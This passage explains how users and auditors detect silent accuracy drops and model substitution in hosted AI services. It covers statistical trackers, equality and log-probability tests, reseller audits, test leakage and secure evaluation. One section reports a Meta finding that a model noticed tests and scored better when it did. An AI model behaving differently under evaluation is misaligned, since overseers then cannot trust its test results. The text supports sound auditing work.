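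The fault was present on at most three of the 22 days on the graph, so unless it lowered the score drastically on those days, most of the monthly fall came from something else, possibly chance. To lower the average for the whole period by four points, the fault would have had to lower the score on those three days by about 29 points, from 58% to 29%. One commenter quoted a score of 50%, apparently for a single recent day, but three days at 50% would have lowered the average by only 1.1 points. Shihipar did not say how much the fault had lowered accuracy, but many readers took the fault as confirmation that the tracker had worked.

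The tracker did less well that spring, when the complaints about Claude Code were well founded. By early April, Anthropic had already made two of the three product changes that it later admitted had lowered quality. Yet StanAngeloff, a Hacker News user who had noticed the decline, saw that the tracker's status was "Nominal". The tracker was therefore showing no alarm while users were getting worse results, though one day's reading doesn't show what the scores were in March.

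There are two likely reasons. An automated test would not normally leave sessions idle, so it would have missed the bug that made Claude lose its reasoning. The tracker could have picked up the lower default effort if it used the default, but that change had reduced quality only slightly in Anthropic's own tests. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* lists the change in score needed for an alarm in this period: 13.8 points for 50 runs, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400. The figure for 50 runs is 1.96 times the 7-point standard error of one day's score, so it still leaves out the error in the baseline. A slight loss could easily have stayed below even the monthly (1,400-run) threshold.

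### LiveNerf's thirty days

NinjaHawk (2026) took more care over the statistics in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*. The project, LiveNerf, began on 24 September 2026, two and a half days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. NinjaHawk first put 2,336 questions from public science, mathematics and general knowledge tests to the model four times each. The model got about 93% right at the first attempt. It answered roughly 97% of the questions either correctly all four times or incorrectly all four times, so NinjaHawk discarded those and kept a fixed panel of 78.

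Every day, LiveNerf sent these 78 questions, and 12 others as a control, through the same version of Claude Code with the same settings. NinjaHawk decided in advance what would count as a change, requiring 99% confidence instead of the usual 95%. NinjaHawk also compared ten-day periods instead of single days, which meant two comparisons in the first month instead of thirty.

| Period | Accuracy | Standard error of the change |
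|---|---|---|
| Days 1–10 (baseline) | 58.4% | |
| Days 11–20 | 59.2% | 1.8 points |
| Days 21–30 | 57.1% | 1.8 points |

Both later periods differed from the baseline by less than one standard error. The standard error of the difference was 1.8 points. It would have been 2.5 points if each period had contained 780 independent answers, all equally likely to be correct. Most of the reduction probably comes from using the same questions in every period.

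The minimum detectable change was about 6.6 points, or five of the panel's 78 questions. If none of the discarded questions had been affected, that loss would have lowered accuracy on all 2,336 questions by only 0.2 points. So LiveNerf could detect a slight weakening if it appeared on questions at the edge of the model's ability. But nobody knows how a drop in accuracy on those questions would affect users' work.

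NinjaHawk also checked whether the panel could detect known changes. Reducing the model's reasoning effort from high to medium lowered accuracy by 4.2 points (standard error 3.9), and reducing it to low lowered accuracy by 8.3 points (standard error 4.5). Neither result would have counted as a change under the project's rule, although the length of the answers fell much more clearly. A ten-day period includes more answers than these trials did, which reduces the standard error to 1.8 points. LiveNerf would then almost certainly detect a true fall of 8.3 points, but it would detect a true fall of 4.2 only about 40% of the time. In any one period, it would therefore probably miss an unannounced switch by Anthropic from high to medium effort for all users.

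A harder trial replaced Opus 5.5 with its predecessor, Opus 5. Accuracy fell by 3.8 points, with a standard error of 6.3, so the panel's results did not distinguish the two models. NinjaHawk concluded that LiveNerf should not be used to rule out such a substitution. A full ten-day period would again have done better, but it would have detected a true difference of 3.8 points only about a third of the time.

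In a review of 80 questions, including two that NinjaHawk later dropped, eight had answer keys that looked wrong and around 30 were ambiguous. The screening helps explain why there were so many. A question with a wrong key can look borderline because a good model usually gives the true answer, which is marked wrong, and occasionally makes the mistake that matches the key. A worse model might score higher on such a question. NinjaHawk left the panel unchanged to avoid altering the measurement halfway through, and calculated separately how much the doubtful questions affected the result. Since the project publishes its logs, anyone can re-mark all the periods with a corrected key.

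Deliberate faults like these are the best available check on a monitoring system. *Benchmarking Methodology for Output Behavior Fault Detection* (Gaikwad, 2026), a working draft for an internet standards body, describes a test in which the tester introduces a fault of known size at a known time, repeats this at least twenty times, and counts how often the monitor detects it. The tester then varies the size of the fault to find the smallest one that the monitor detects at the chosen rate. Gaikwad requires anyone who publishes that figure to publish the false-alarm rate too, because a monitor that constantly raises alarms will catch every fault. Outside testers can't break an operator's servers, but they can lower a setting or call an older model, as NinjaHawk did.

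### When a test finds no decline

LiveNerf's last full comparison estimated the change in accuracy at −1.5 points. With a standard error of 1.8, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of 2. The data are compatible both with no change and with a fall of 4 points, which is about the size of the decline that the switch to medium effort seemed to cause. A result that is not statistically significant means only that the test could not rule out chance. A very small test would almost never detect a decline, so its failure to find one would not be evidence that services are stable.

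To show that a service has *not* become worse, a user has to first decide on the largest fall in accuracy it could accept, and then check whether the confidence interval excludes anything bigger. Suppose the clinic chooses three points, and in June six scans have gone from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. The measured fall is half a point, with a standard error of 0.8, so the interval extends to a fall of about 2.1 points. The clinic can then say that any loss of accuracy is probably smaller than three points. With 100 scans instead of 400 and the same proportion of changes, the interval would extend to a fall of about 3.6 points, and the clinic could not rule out a three-point loss.

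Even a narrow interval applies only to what the test measures. LiveNerf used one fixed version of Claude Code, so it would have missed faults in later versions, such as the ones Anthropic introduced that spring. It could not detect a decline that happened in the two and a half days before it started, and it did not test long conversations or programming projects. NinjaHawk therefore claimed only that LiveNerf had found no sustained change on this panel.

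Publishing a test's minimum detectable change helps readers judge a result of this kind, but Gaikwad warns that it also shows how large a fault can go unnoticed. An operator could learn from LiveNerf's report that a cost-saving change that lowered scores on such questions by 3 points would probably go undetected.

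## Detecting a change of model without marking answers

A cost-saving change too small to show in LiveNerf's scores might still show in the answers themselves, as it did when NinjaHawk lowered the reasoning effort and the length of the answers changed. A user can therefore check whether a service still runs the same model, separately from whether it has become less accurate. Measuring accuracy requires the correct answers, but this check only requires comparing the service's current answers with its earlier ones or with those of a trusted copy of the model.

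The clinic could detect a change of model using scans that nobody has diagnosed. Suppose its classifier attaches a confidence score to each label, and always gives the same scan the same score unless the service changes. The clinic saves the scores for 20 of these scans in January and sends the scans again in June. If one score has moved from 0.61 to 0.58, something in the service has changed, though the clinic can't tell whether its patients now get better or worse answers.

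Because a language model's answers vary from run to run, its tester has to compare *distributions*, meaning how often each possible answer comes up.

### A prompt with two likely answers

Suppose a model asked to name a colour in one word answers "blue" and "green" equally often. A tester who asks 100 times gets "blue" 50 times in January and 70 times in June. Neither answer is wrong, but an unchanged model would produce a gap that wide less than 1% of the time.

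The tester can make this prompt far more sensitive by lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. The model gives every candidate word a numerical score. If "blue" scores *d* higher than "green" and no other word comes close, then at temperature *T*

probability of "blue" = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*))

When the two words are tied, *d* is 0 and each has a 50% probability at any temperature. If an update then raises the score of "blue" by 0.1, its probability at a temperature of 1 rises only to 52.5%, and the tester would need about 6,300 requests before the update and as many after it to have an 80% chance of noticing. At a temperature of 0.01, the probability rises to 99.995%, and a few requests would reveal the change. If "blue" had led by 5 from the start, the model would have answered "blue" every time at the low temperature, before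 and after the update.

### Comparing a service with a copy of the model

Some developers release their models openly, so anyone can download and run a copy. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used such copies to check companies that sell access to the same models. The researchers had the copy and the service each continue the openings of 25 Wikipedia passages about ten times, then counted the positions at which two continuations had different characters. If both run the same model, the service's continuations should differ from the copy's no more than the copy's differ from each other. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, a tester can repeatedly shuffle all the continuations into two random piles and see how often the piles differ as much as the real samples do.

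Researchers tested 31 *endpoints* (an endpoint is one model as sold by one company) in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the Llama models Meta had released, and each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's version of one Llama model was about as far from Meta's original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Distance is only a rough guide to accuracy. On a programming test, it accounted for about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gaps between services.

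In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose a test that needs only one reply per prompt from the service. The tester sends the service 100 ordinary user requests and has a local copy of the expected model answer each one 100 times. The tester scores every reply by how high its words rank in the copy's list of probable next words, then finds where the service's reply to each request falls among the copy's 100. If the models are the same, the service's reply is equally likely to fall anywhere, so about ten of its 100 replies should land in each tenth of the scale. If the replies cluster at one end, the models differ.

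This test missed most copies of Gemma and Mistral whose numbers had been rounded to 8 bits, as did the two tests that Zhu and colleagues compared it with. It was less affected by trivial differences than Gao and colleagues' test, which rejected Hugging Face's version of Mistral in every trial because the service left out a space at the start of each reply. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, Gao and colleagues' test rejected that version in only 21% of trials.

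The rank-based test works only for models that the tester can run locally. Gao and colleagues' test can also use earlier replies from the same service as its reference, so it can track closed models. However, repeatedly sampling whole passages is expensive.

### Tracking a single word

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a much cheaper method for services that reveal the probabilities of their most likely next tokens. The tester sends the letter "x", asks for one token, and records the probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates. In the colour example, the tester would read the 50% instead of estimating it from 100 answers. The probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, partly because a server processes many users' requests together, so the tester compares averages.

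The researchers tested this on small models that they had altered by known amounts. With ten replies from each version, the method scored 0.915, compared with 0.878 for the algebra questions on the same scale. Gao and colleagues' test scored 0.670. The main limitation is that only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, returned the probabilities.

At the token prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, checking one endpoint every hour for a year costs $0.14 with this method, $146 with Gao and colleagues' method and $332 with the algebra questions. Each check sends one "x", 25 passages or 100 algebra questions, respectively. Because each prompt is sent only once an hour, a comparison based on ten replies per prompt from each period would have to pool ten hours of replies for each period. Asking the algebra questions once a day instead would cost about $14 a year. These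 figures exclude staff time and any investigation after an alarm.

The researchers then checked 189 endpoints from 10 operators every hour for more than four months. They compared each run of 24 replies with the 24 before it. They counted a difference as a change only if it was large in itself and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average.

| Operator | Endpoints | Combined years of tracking | Suspected changes |
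|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 189 | 42.8 | 37 |

The 37 suspected changes affected 29 endpoints, and two of the changes appeared in both the free and paid versions of a model. At this rate, a user of one endpoint could expect a change about every 14 months. Openly released models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes. They probably made up most of the endpoints too, but the result still matters to users who assume that a published model stays the same wherever they buy it.

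No operator confirmed any of the changes. When the researchers asked about some early ones, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The threshold was strict, so most of the 37 changes are unlikely to be due to chance, but smaller changes probably went undetected.

### Inputs on the border between two answers

Most services return only text. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts like the colour question, called border inputs, at the lowest temperature available. The method finds them by sending short random inputs three times each and keeping any that produce more than one answer. A prompt with two equally likely answers passes this check 75% of the time. Exact ties should almost never happen in theory, but rounding and server noise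 create enough of them that the method found border inputs on about three-quarters of 131 endpoints.

B3IT sends the model five border inputs, 50 times each to set a baseline and three times each at every later check. After even a slight change, the model tends to settle on one answer to each input. An unchanged model with two equally likely answers to each input would give three identical replies to every one of the five only about once in a thousand checks.

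Hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. This is more than the $0.14 figure, but it covers 15 requests an hour, enough for a complete check each time. In a field trial, daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days detected eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one. The old name still worked, so customers who hadn't read the notice could easily have missed the switch.

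Operators could save testers this trouble by reliably labelling each version of a service, but the most detailed label available has not been reliable. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent the same prompt with the same settings for two months and recorded the "system fingerprint" that OpenAI attached to its replies. Each of six model names produced between 37 and 223 different fingerprints, even though four of the names referred to dated versions that customers expect to stay fixed. Users can't tell which changes matter when the label changes so often, and OpenAI is now phasing out the fingerprint.

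### Checking resellers

Unlike most users, a relay's customers can often buy the advertised model from its developer and compare it with what the relay provides. Testing whether the two models are the same doesn't require inputs with known labels, as Canim and colleagues' test for resellers did.

*KBF* uses questions about obscure facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. Suppose the real model always dates a minor battle to 1643. Even if that date is wrong, a relay that returns 1651 is probably running a different model. The method caught all 155 substitutions that could have saved a relay money or trouble, and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine models. On six real platforms, 7 of 28 endpoints failed. Once the questions have been written, an audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67.

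In October 2026, Miao, Huang and colleagues published a still cheaper test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* The test uses five prompts that ask the model to pick from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. The tester sends each prompt to the relay 50 times and compares the choices with 1,000 stored replies per prompt from a trusted source. For the four models whose costs the researchers calculated, an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 and reached the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time.

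That accuracy depends on the relay leaving the settings unchanged. When Miao and colleagues told a genuine DeepSeek model to answer directly, use lower case or reply in a fixed data format, it passed at most 1% of audits. A relay that adds its own instructions could therefore fail an audit without having swapped the model, though customers might object to hidden instructions too.

Substitution can also greatly reduce the accuracy users get. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined three unofficial resellers and found that 11 of 24 endpoints failed an identity check. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% when bought from Google and about 37% through each of the three resellers. The identity check alone would not have shown the size of this drop.

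### When the model changes but accuracy doesn't

Many detected changes are harmless. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a public tracker that compares 800 short replies at a time. In December 2025 the tracker detected a change at the company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. In the 189-endpoint study, one of the changes at Chutes altered only the text of the tokens and not the probabilities, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits up words. Such tests will also flag a change when an operator fixes a fault or installs a better model.

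Tests can also differ on what counts as the same model. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which software tools a model selects. It accepted seven of nine OpenRouter endpoints as genuine, while the rank-based test accepted two and Gao and colleagues' test accepted one. The results differed partly because some operators had added hidden instructions, which changed the wording of replies more than the choice of tools. A user who needs a particular output format might care about the wording, while someone running an automated assistant might care more about the tools.

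Conversely, a service can get worse without setting off an alarm. A tracker that queries the API would not have detected the changes Anthropic made to Claude Code in spring 2026. A one-word tracker inside Claude Code would probably have detected the new limit on reply length, because the limit was an added instruction and so changed the model's input. It would probably have missed the bug in idle sessions.

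Rare faults are also hard to catch this way. In August 2025, Anthropic sent 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers. A tracker sending that model 24 requests a day would have reached a wrong server about once every five days.

### Using a cheap alarm to trigger an accuracy test

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* proposes running the cheap check often and starting a fuller investigation when it finds a change. This suits accuracy tests, which need many questions but don't need to run every day. Detecting a fall from 58% to 54% takes 2,400 runs before the change and 2,400 after it, and each set would take 48 days at Marginlab's pace. A tester who runs the cheap check every hour could complete the first 2,400 runs at the start and wait until the check finds a change. The tester would then do another 2,400 as quickly as the service allows, compare the two scores once, and keep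 the new runs as the next baseline.

At the rate of change in the 189-endpoint study, this would take about 4,500 runs in the first year, compared with 18,250 for daily testing. It also requires only one or two planned comparisons instead of hundreds of daily ones, each of which could raise a false alarm. The first set of runs has to come before the alarm, because the old version may no longer be available afterwards.

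The clinic could resend its 20 undiagnosed scans every morning and run the 400 diagnosed ones only when a confidence score changes. It should still run the full test every few months in case the morning check has missed a change in the model. Ginart and colleagues' method likewise never stops marking cases altogether. On some services, such checks are useless as an alarm. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues found that nearly every check of one model at the company DeepInfra registered a change, so a tester there would do better to run the accuracy test on a fixed schedule.

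## How a hidden test stops being hidden

Each time the clinic runs its test, it sends the operator all 400 scans without the diagnoses. The operator can still store the scans, learn from any scores it sees, or recognise the clinic and give it better answers than it gives other customers.

### Questions in the operator's logs

Truong and colleagues point out that the operator of a remote model can log every question sent to it, and that logged questions can end up in later training data by accident. The log doesn't contain the answer key, but the operator could get one by paying a doctor to read 400 scans. Repetition also helps the operator pick out the clinic's test scans, because they arrive at every run, while an ordinary patient's scan usually arrives once.

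The large language-model companies limit how they use such logs. OpenAI promises not to train on data sent through its API unless the customer opts in, but by default it keeps prompts and replies for up to 30 days to check for misuse. Anthropic's *API and data retention* contains a similar promise about training. A 30-day limit does little to protect a test that runs at least once a month, because the operator always has a copy from the latest run.

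Both companies also offer *zero data retention*, under which they store neither the prompt nor the reply after answering. OpenAI reaffirmed its offer in August 2026, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*. Customers need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can withdraw the arrangement for particular models after written notice. The arrangement doesn't cover the parts of the API for running evaluations, uploading files or sending questions in batches, which are the most convenient ones for a tester.

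Anthropic's version also excludes batches and consumer subscriptions, so Anthropic will store the questions of anyone who tests the consumer app. The company requires 30 days' retention for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, unless the customer has a special arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company can detect some attacks only by comparing many requests. If its safety systems flag something, Anthropic may keep it for up to two years, so it might store test questions about toxins or hacking for longer than questions about tax law.

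Users can verify only a little of this. They can check their contract and account settings. Anthropic's API also rejects requests to Claude Fable 5 from an organisation that hasn't turned retention on, which is evidence of how Anthropic has configured the account but not of what happens to the data. Some customers can hold the encryption keys to their stored data and see a record of access by Anthropic's staff, but Anthropic's software still has to read each question to answer it.

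For the rest, users depend on the company's promises and the threat of a lawsuit. A large operator would risk a great deal by secretly training on business customers' data, so a deliberate breach is probably unlikely. Promises from an unofficial reseller that already swaps models are much less trustworthy.

### What scores give away

An operator that sees its scores on a hidden test can fit its model to the test without seeing the test itself. Suppose it tries 20 new versions of the classifier, all as accurate as the current one, and learns each version's score on the 400 scans. Each version's answers differ from the current one's on 40 scans, and on average half of those changes are corrections. The standard error of each difference in score is then 1.6 points, and the highest-scoring of the 20 versions will typically score about 3 points above the current one by chance. If the operator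 releases that version, its score rises from 92% to 95%, but it is no more accurate on patients' scans than before.

A developer can raise a test score much more by combining versions that scored well by chance than by picking the best one. In an extreme case, every version labels scans "disease" or "no disease" at random, so its true accuracy is 50%. The developer submits 101 of them, reverses all the answers of any that scored below 50%, and builds a final version that takes a majority vote. After the reversals, each version agrees with the answer key on about 52% of the test scans. The majority vote is right on about 66% of the test scans, but still on only 50% of any other scans. With 401 random versions, the vote would score about 79%. The best single version would score only about 56% with 101 versions and 57% with 401.

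The majority vote is an *adaptive* submission, meaning that the developer used earlier scores to design it. With *k* adaptive submissions on *n* questions, the gap between the test score and the true accuracy can grow like √(*k*/*n*). If the developer fixes all the submissions in advance, the largest gap grows only like √((log *k*)/*n*). Hardt (2017) contrasts these two rates in *Climbing a shaky ladder*. Quadrupling the number of submissions doubles the first expression but hardly changes the second. In the example, it raised the vote's undeserved gain from 16 points to 29.

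In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a remedy for machine-learning competitions. The organiser publishes a new score only if it is clearly better than the last one published. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) sets out the steps. The organiser calculates each new submission's error rate on the hidden questions and compares it with the lowest rate published so far. If the new rate is lower by more than a fixed margin, the organiser publishes it. Otherwise the developer sees the old rate again.

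Suppose the margin is five points and the first random version scores 50%. If a later version scores 55% or less, the developer learns only that it did not score above 55%. Only about one random version in 50 would score above 55%, and the threshold would then rise to at least 60%. The developer can no longer sort the versions into lucky and unlucky ones, so the majority vote stops working.

The remedy needs a larger test. To halve the possible error, the organiser needs four times as many questions if the developer fixes the submissions in advance, about eight times as many under Blum and Hardt's guarantee, and between five and six times as many under an improved version by Hardt. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the rule may still be vulnerable to a developer with many accounts, because the number of questions required grows in proportion to the number of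 accounts.

A worse defect for monitoring is that the rule reports only new records, so if the classifier's accuracy fell from 92% to 85%, the published score would stay at 92%. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes a method of the same name that suits monitoring better. It gives access to the test only through a differentially private program, which limits how much any single question can affect the result, usually by adding random noise. Such a program could report falls as well as rises, but the noise would increase the minimum detectable change. A rating service could also round its scores or publish them less often, though Blum and Hardt call such measures poorly understood.

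In practice, reusing a hidden test set has usually done little damage. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Participants saw their scores on one hidden test set throughout each competition, and a second set, used only once, decided the final ranking. Comparing the two rankings gave little evidence that participants had substantially overfitted to the first set. But participants knew they would be ranked on a second set, which gave them a reason to avoid overfitting that an operator rated on the same questions every year does not have.

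How fast scores reveal a hidden test also depends on who sees them. A service that rates only released models, once a month, gives each operator about a dozen scores a year, far fewer than the operator could collect by privately testing unreleased versions. The clinic can avoid this kind of leak entirely by keeping the scores from the operator. If it has to complain about a decline, it can say how large the decline was without saying which scans the classifier got wrong.

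### Special treatment of testers

Companies have improved the results that testers see without improving the rest of the service as much. Reuters (2025) reviewed internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, about scam advertisements in Japan in 2024. Japanese regulators were checking for scams by searching the Ad Library, Meta's public database of its advertisements. Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity, which would cost it revenue.

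Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find scams in the library. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 in a week, and none on the last four days. A prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not require verification. Meta added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for other markets, including the United States and Europe.

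A Meta spokesman told Reuters that this was not misleading, because the company removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library, so fewer scams in the library meant fewer on the platforms. Users did stop seeing the deleted ads. But the regulators could use their searches to judge the total number of scams only while Meta treated the ads that appeared in them like any others, so after the clean-up the results were a poor guide to the scams that nobody had searched for.

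Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and then turned the pollution controls fully on. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides in normal driving. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring cars on the road. Neither Meta nor Volkswagen was answering test questions with a remote model, so these cases are evidence that large companies will sometimes treat tests differently from ordinary use, but not of how often model operators do.

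An operator may not have to change many answers to hide a problem. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, studied audits of whether a classifier gives favourable answers equally often to two groups of people. Operators usually know about such audits or can easily detect them. With 200 people in each group, changing one answer shifts a group's rate of favourable answers by half a percentage point, so two changes can hide a one-point disparity. Hiding the clinic's fall in accuracy from 92% to 85% would be harder, because the operator would have to correct 28 of its 60 wrong answers and would need a better model or a doctor to find them.

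An auditor can look for altered answers with *verification queries*, which are questions whose ordinary answer from the service the auditor already knows, perhaps from having asked them earlier through the public API. Suppose the operator alters *m* of the *n* answers in a test that includes *k* verification queries. If *q* is the probability that the operator can't tell a given verification query from the other questions, then

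probability of catching at least one altered answer = 1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)ᵏ

If the operator has altered 28 of 400 answers and can't recognise any of the 50 verification queries, the chance of catching the operator is 97%. If the operator recognises half of the queries, the chance falls to 83%. If the operator has altered only two answers and recognises none of the queries, it is 22%. The method works best on a classifier that always gives the same output for the same scan. A language model's answers vary even without tampering, so one changed answer doesn't prove that the operator altered it.

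### Models that notice tests

A language model may also recognise a test without any instruction from its operator. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 2026, Meta describes searching the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test. Such signs appeared much more often on public tests than on Meta's internal ones. The report's summary gives average rates of 19.8% and 2.0%, while a later section gives 17.6% and 1.0%. Meta suggests that the model may have been trained on text about the public tests, or that the internal ones looked more realistic.

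On three evaluations, the model did better in the runs where it wrote that it might be in a test. Meta cautions that other differences between the runs could explain this, and that a model may detect a test without mentioning it. Most of these evaluations measured conduct, such as honesty. Suspecting a test probably matters less for factual questions because it doesn't give the model the answer, though the model might guess less often. The finding is another reason to keep questions unpublished and make them resemble ordinary requests.

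### Practical defences

A tester can hide its identity by using an ordinary paid account, much as Consumer Reports buys products anonymously. This costs little more than the subscription. But a tester must apply to the company for zero data retention, so it usually has to choose between staying anonymous and limiting the logs. For a published rating, anonymity probably matters more. An operator that recognises a rating service can give it better answers the same day without breaking its promises about customers' data, whereas secretly training on the questions would break them. The clinic needs anonymity less because it is already an ordinary customer.

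Anonymity fails if the questions look like a test. Exam questions stand out among a chatbot's usual requests, so it is better to take questions from real use. The clinic's scans already come from real use, but someone who tests a language model this way has to remove private details from users' requests and pay experts to answer them. Even then, the operator can recognize reused questions by matching them against its records. Changing the names and numbers in a question prevents exact matching, but each changed question needs a new answer and may be easier or harder than the original.

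Timing can also reveal a test. If 400 scans arrive together on the first night of every month, the operator can tell they are a test without examining them. The clinic can instead send 20 on each of 20 working days, mixed in with that day's 80 or so patient scans, but this makes short faults harder to detect. If a fault lowered accuracy by 20 points for three days, it would affect only 60 of the test scans and lower the month's score by 3 points, which the clinic might attribute to chance.

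Retiring questions after use protects against both logging and leaks through scores. If the clinic used each scan only once, nothing the operator had stored would help it at the next run. But the clinic would need 400 newly confirmed diagnoses for every run, or 4,800 a year for a monthly test. It would also lose the precision that comes from using the same scans twice. Running the test every quarter and replacing 100 scans each time takes only 400 new diagnoses a year, but the operator sees each scan four times. Retiring scans does not protect against an operator that recognises the clinic's account.

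A clinic can look for a leak by comparing the classifier's accuracy on used and fresh scans, which is easier if it holds some scans back from the start. It might draw 600 scans at random, use 400 of them for a year, and then send all 600 together. If the classifier scored 92% on the used scans and 84% on the unused ones, chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than once in 100 comparisons. A comparison of this size would detect a true gap of eight points about 80% of the time, so it would miss many smaller leaks. The clinic also can't use the 200 scans as a reserve again, because the operator has now seen them.

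If the operator favours everything that comes from the clinic's account, the model will score equally well on used and unused scans. The clinic could then ask another clinic to send the same scans through its own account, if privacy rules allow it and both clinics use the same software version. A much lower score from the second account would suggest special treatment. Only cryptographic methods or sealed hardware could keep the second clinic's requests from leaving another copy of the scans in the operator's logs.

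## Tests in which neither side sees the other's data

The operator gets a copy of the clinic's scans because the model runs on the operator's computers. The clinic could avoid this by running the model itself, but it would need the model's *weights*, the stored numbers that training produces. The operator guards the weights more closely than anything else and won't hand them over, since a customer with a copy would have no need to pay for the service. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator that has received an unprotected copy of a leading model's weights so that a test could stay secret.

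Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell (2018), in *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation*, proposed that buyer and seller compute a model's score together, without the buyer revealing the test or the seller revealing the model. They had Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests in mind, and proved that for any finite test the seller knows in advance, a model can pass it perfectly and be wrong about everything else. Hiding the model protects the seller, because a buyer who had it could pick questions it gets wrong and use the low score to bargain down the price.

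### Three arrangements and what they cost

*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can run such tests in several ways, which differ in whom the parties have to trust.

Both sides can give their files to a third party, which runs the test on its own machine and reports the score. This needs no special technology, but the third party sees both the questions and the model, and could leak either.

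Both sides can instead encrypt their files and send them to a *sealed environment*, which is hardware that runs the model on the data without showing either side the other's files. The hardware also proves what it ran. The two sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the software inside, rather than trusting a person with their files.

In the last arrangement, the two sides compute on encrypted data, so neither hands over anything readable. One method splits every number into two random-looking parts that add up to it. If a pixel in a scan has the value 7, the clinic might keep 4,912 and send the operator −4,905. The operator splits its weights in the same way. Each side can add its own parts alone, but the two must exchange messages to multiply hidden numbers, and a neural network does a great many multiplications. At the end, the two sides combine only their parts of the score.

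Rajore and colleagues timed all three arrangements on VGG16, an image classifier, and on Llama 2 7B, a small language model.

| Arrangement | VGG16: seconds per image | VGG16: data sent for 10,000 images | Llama 2: seconds per question | Llama 2: data sent for 5,153 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third party | 0.00055 | 0.69 GB | 0.053 | 25.5 GB |
| Sealed environment | 0.00058 | 0.69 GB | 0.054 | 25.5 GB |
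| Encrypted computation | 0.329 | 3,167 GB | 12.3 | 198,997 GB |

The sealed environment added about 5% to the running time for the image classifier and 1% for the language model. Encrypted computation took about 600 times as long as the third party's machine for the classifier and 230 times as long for the language model. If the clinic's classifier resembled VGG16, an encrypted test on 400 scans would still take only a little over two minutes and transfer about 127 GB, over a connection as fast as the experiment's. The language model's test would take more than 17 hours.

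Encrypted computation has two other drawbacks. Both sides must know the model's general structure, though not its weights. The fastest versions also assume that each side faithfully runs the agreed program, which is hard to rely on when the operator is suspected of cheating. Slower versions don't need this assumption.

The score reveals something about the questions no matter how well the computation is hidden. Buchsbaum and colleagues therefore proposed reporting only a pass or fail, with some random noise added. They showed that a test of *n* questions could then assess roughly *n*² models before it needed replacing. But a pass or fail would be of little use to a clinic that wants to know how far accuracy has fallen.

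### How a sealed environment proves what it runs

The manufacturer of a suitable chip burns secret numbers into it, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When a sealed environment starts, the chip creates a second, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the environment holds in memory. Even someone who owns the machine or takes it apart finds only encrypted data.

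The hardware records a hash of each layer of software as it loads, and the chip signs the list of hashes. Before sending any data, each party requests this signed list. The request includes a fresh random number, which the reply must contain, so that nobody can pass off an old list as new. The party checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those of the software it has agreed to. If they match, it encrypts its file so that only this environment can open it.

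A matching hash proves that the software is the agreed version, but not that the agreed version is safe. Outsiders therefore need to be able to read the source code, build the software themselves and get the same hash.

In a test of a commercial model, the operator's program for running the model and the auditor's program for marking the answers may also contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose that each side show the other its code with the sensitive parts blacked out. An automatic check would then confirm that those parts use only functions from an approved list. These functions, such as adding two tables of numbers, cannot send data out of the environment.

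### Google DeepMind's pilot

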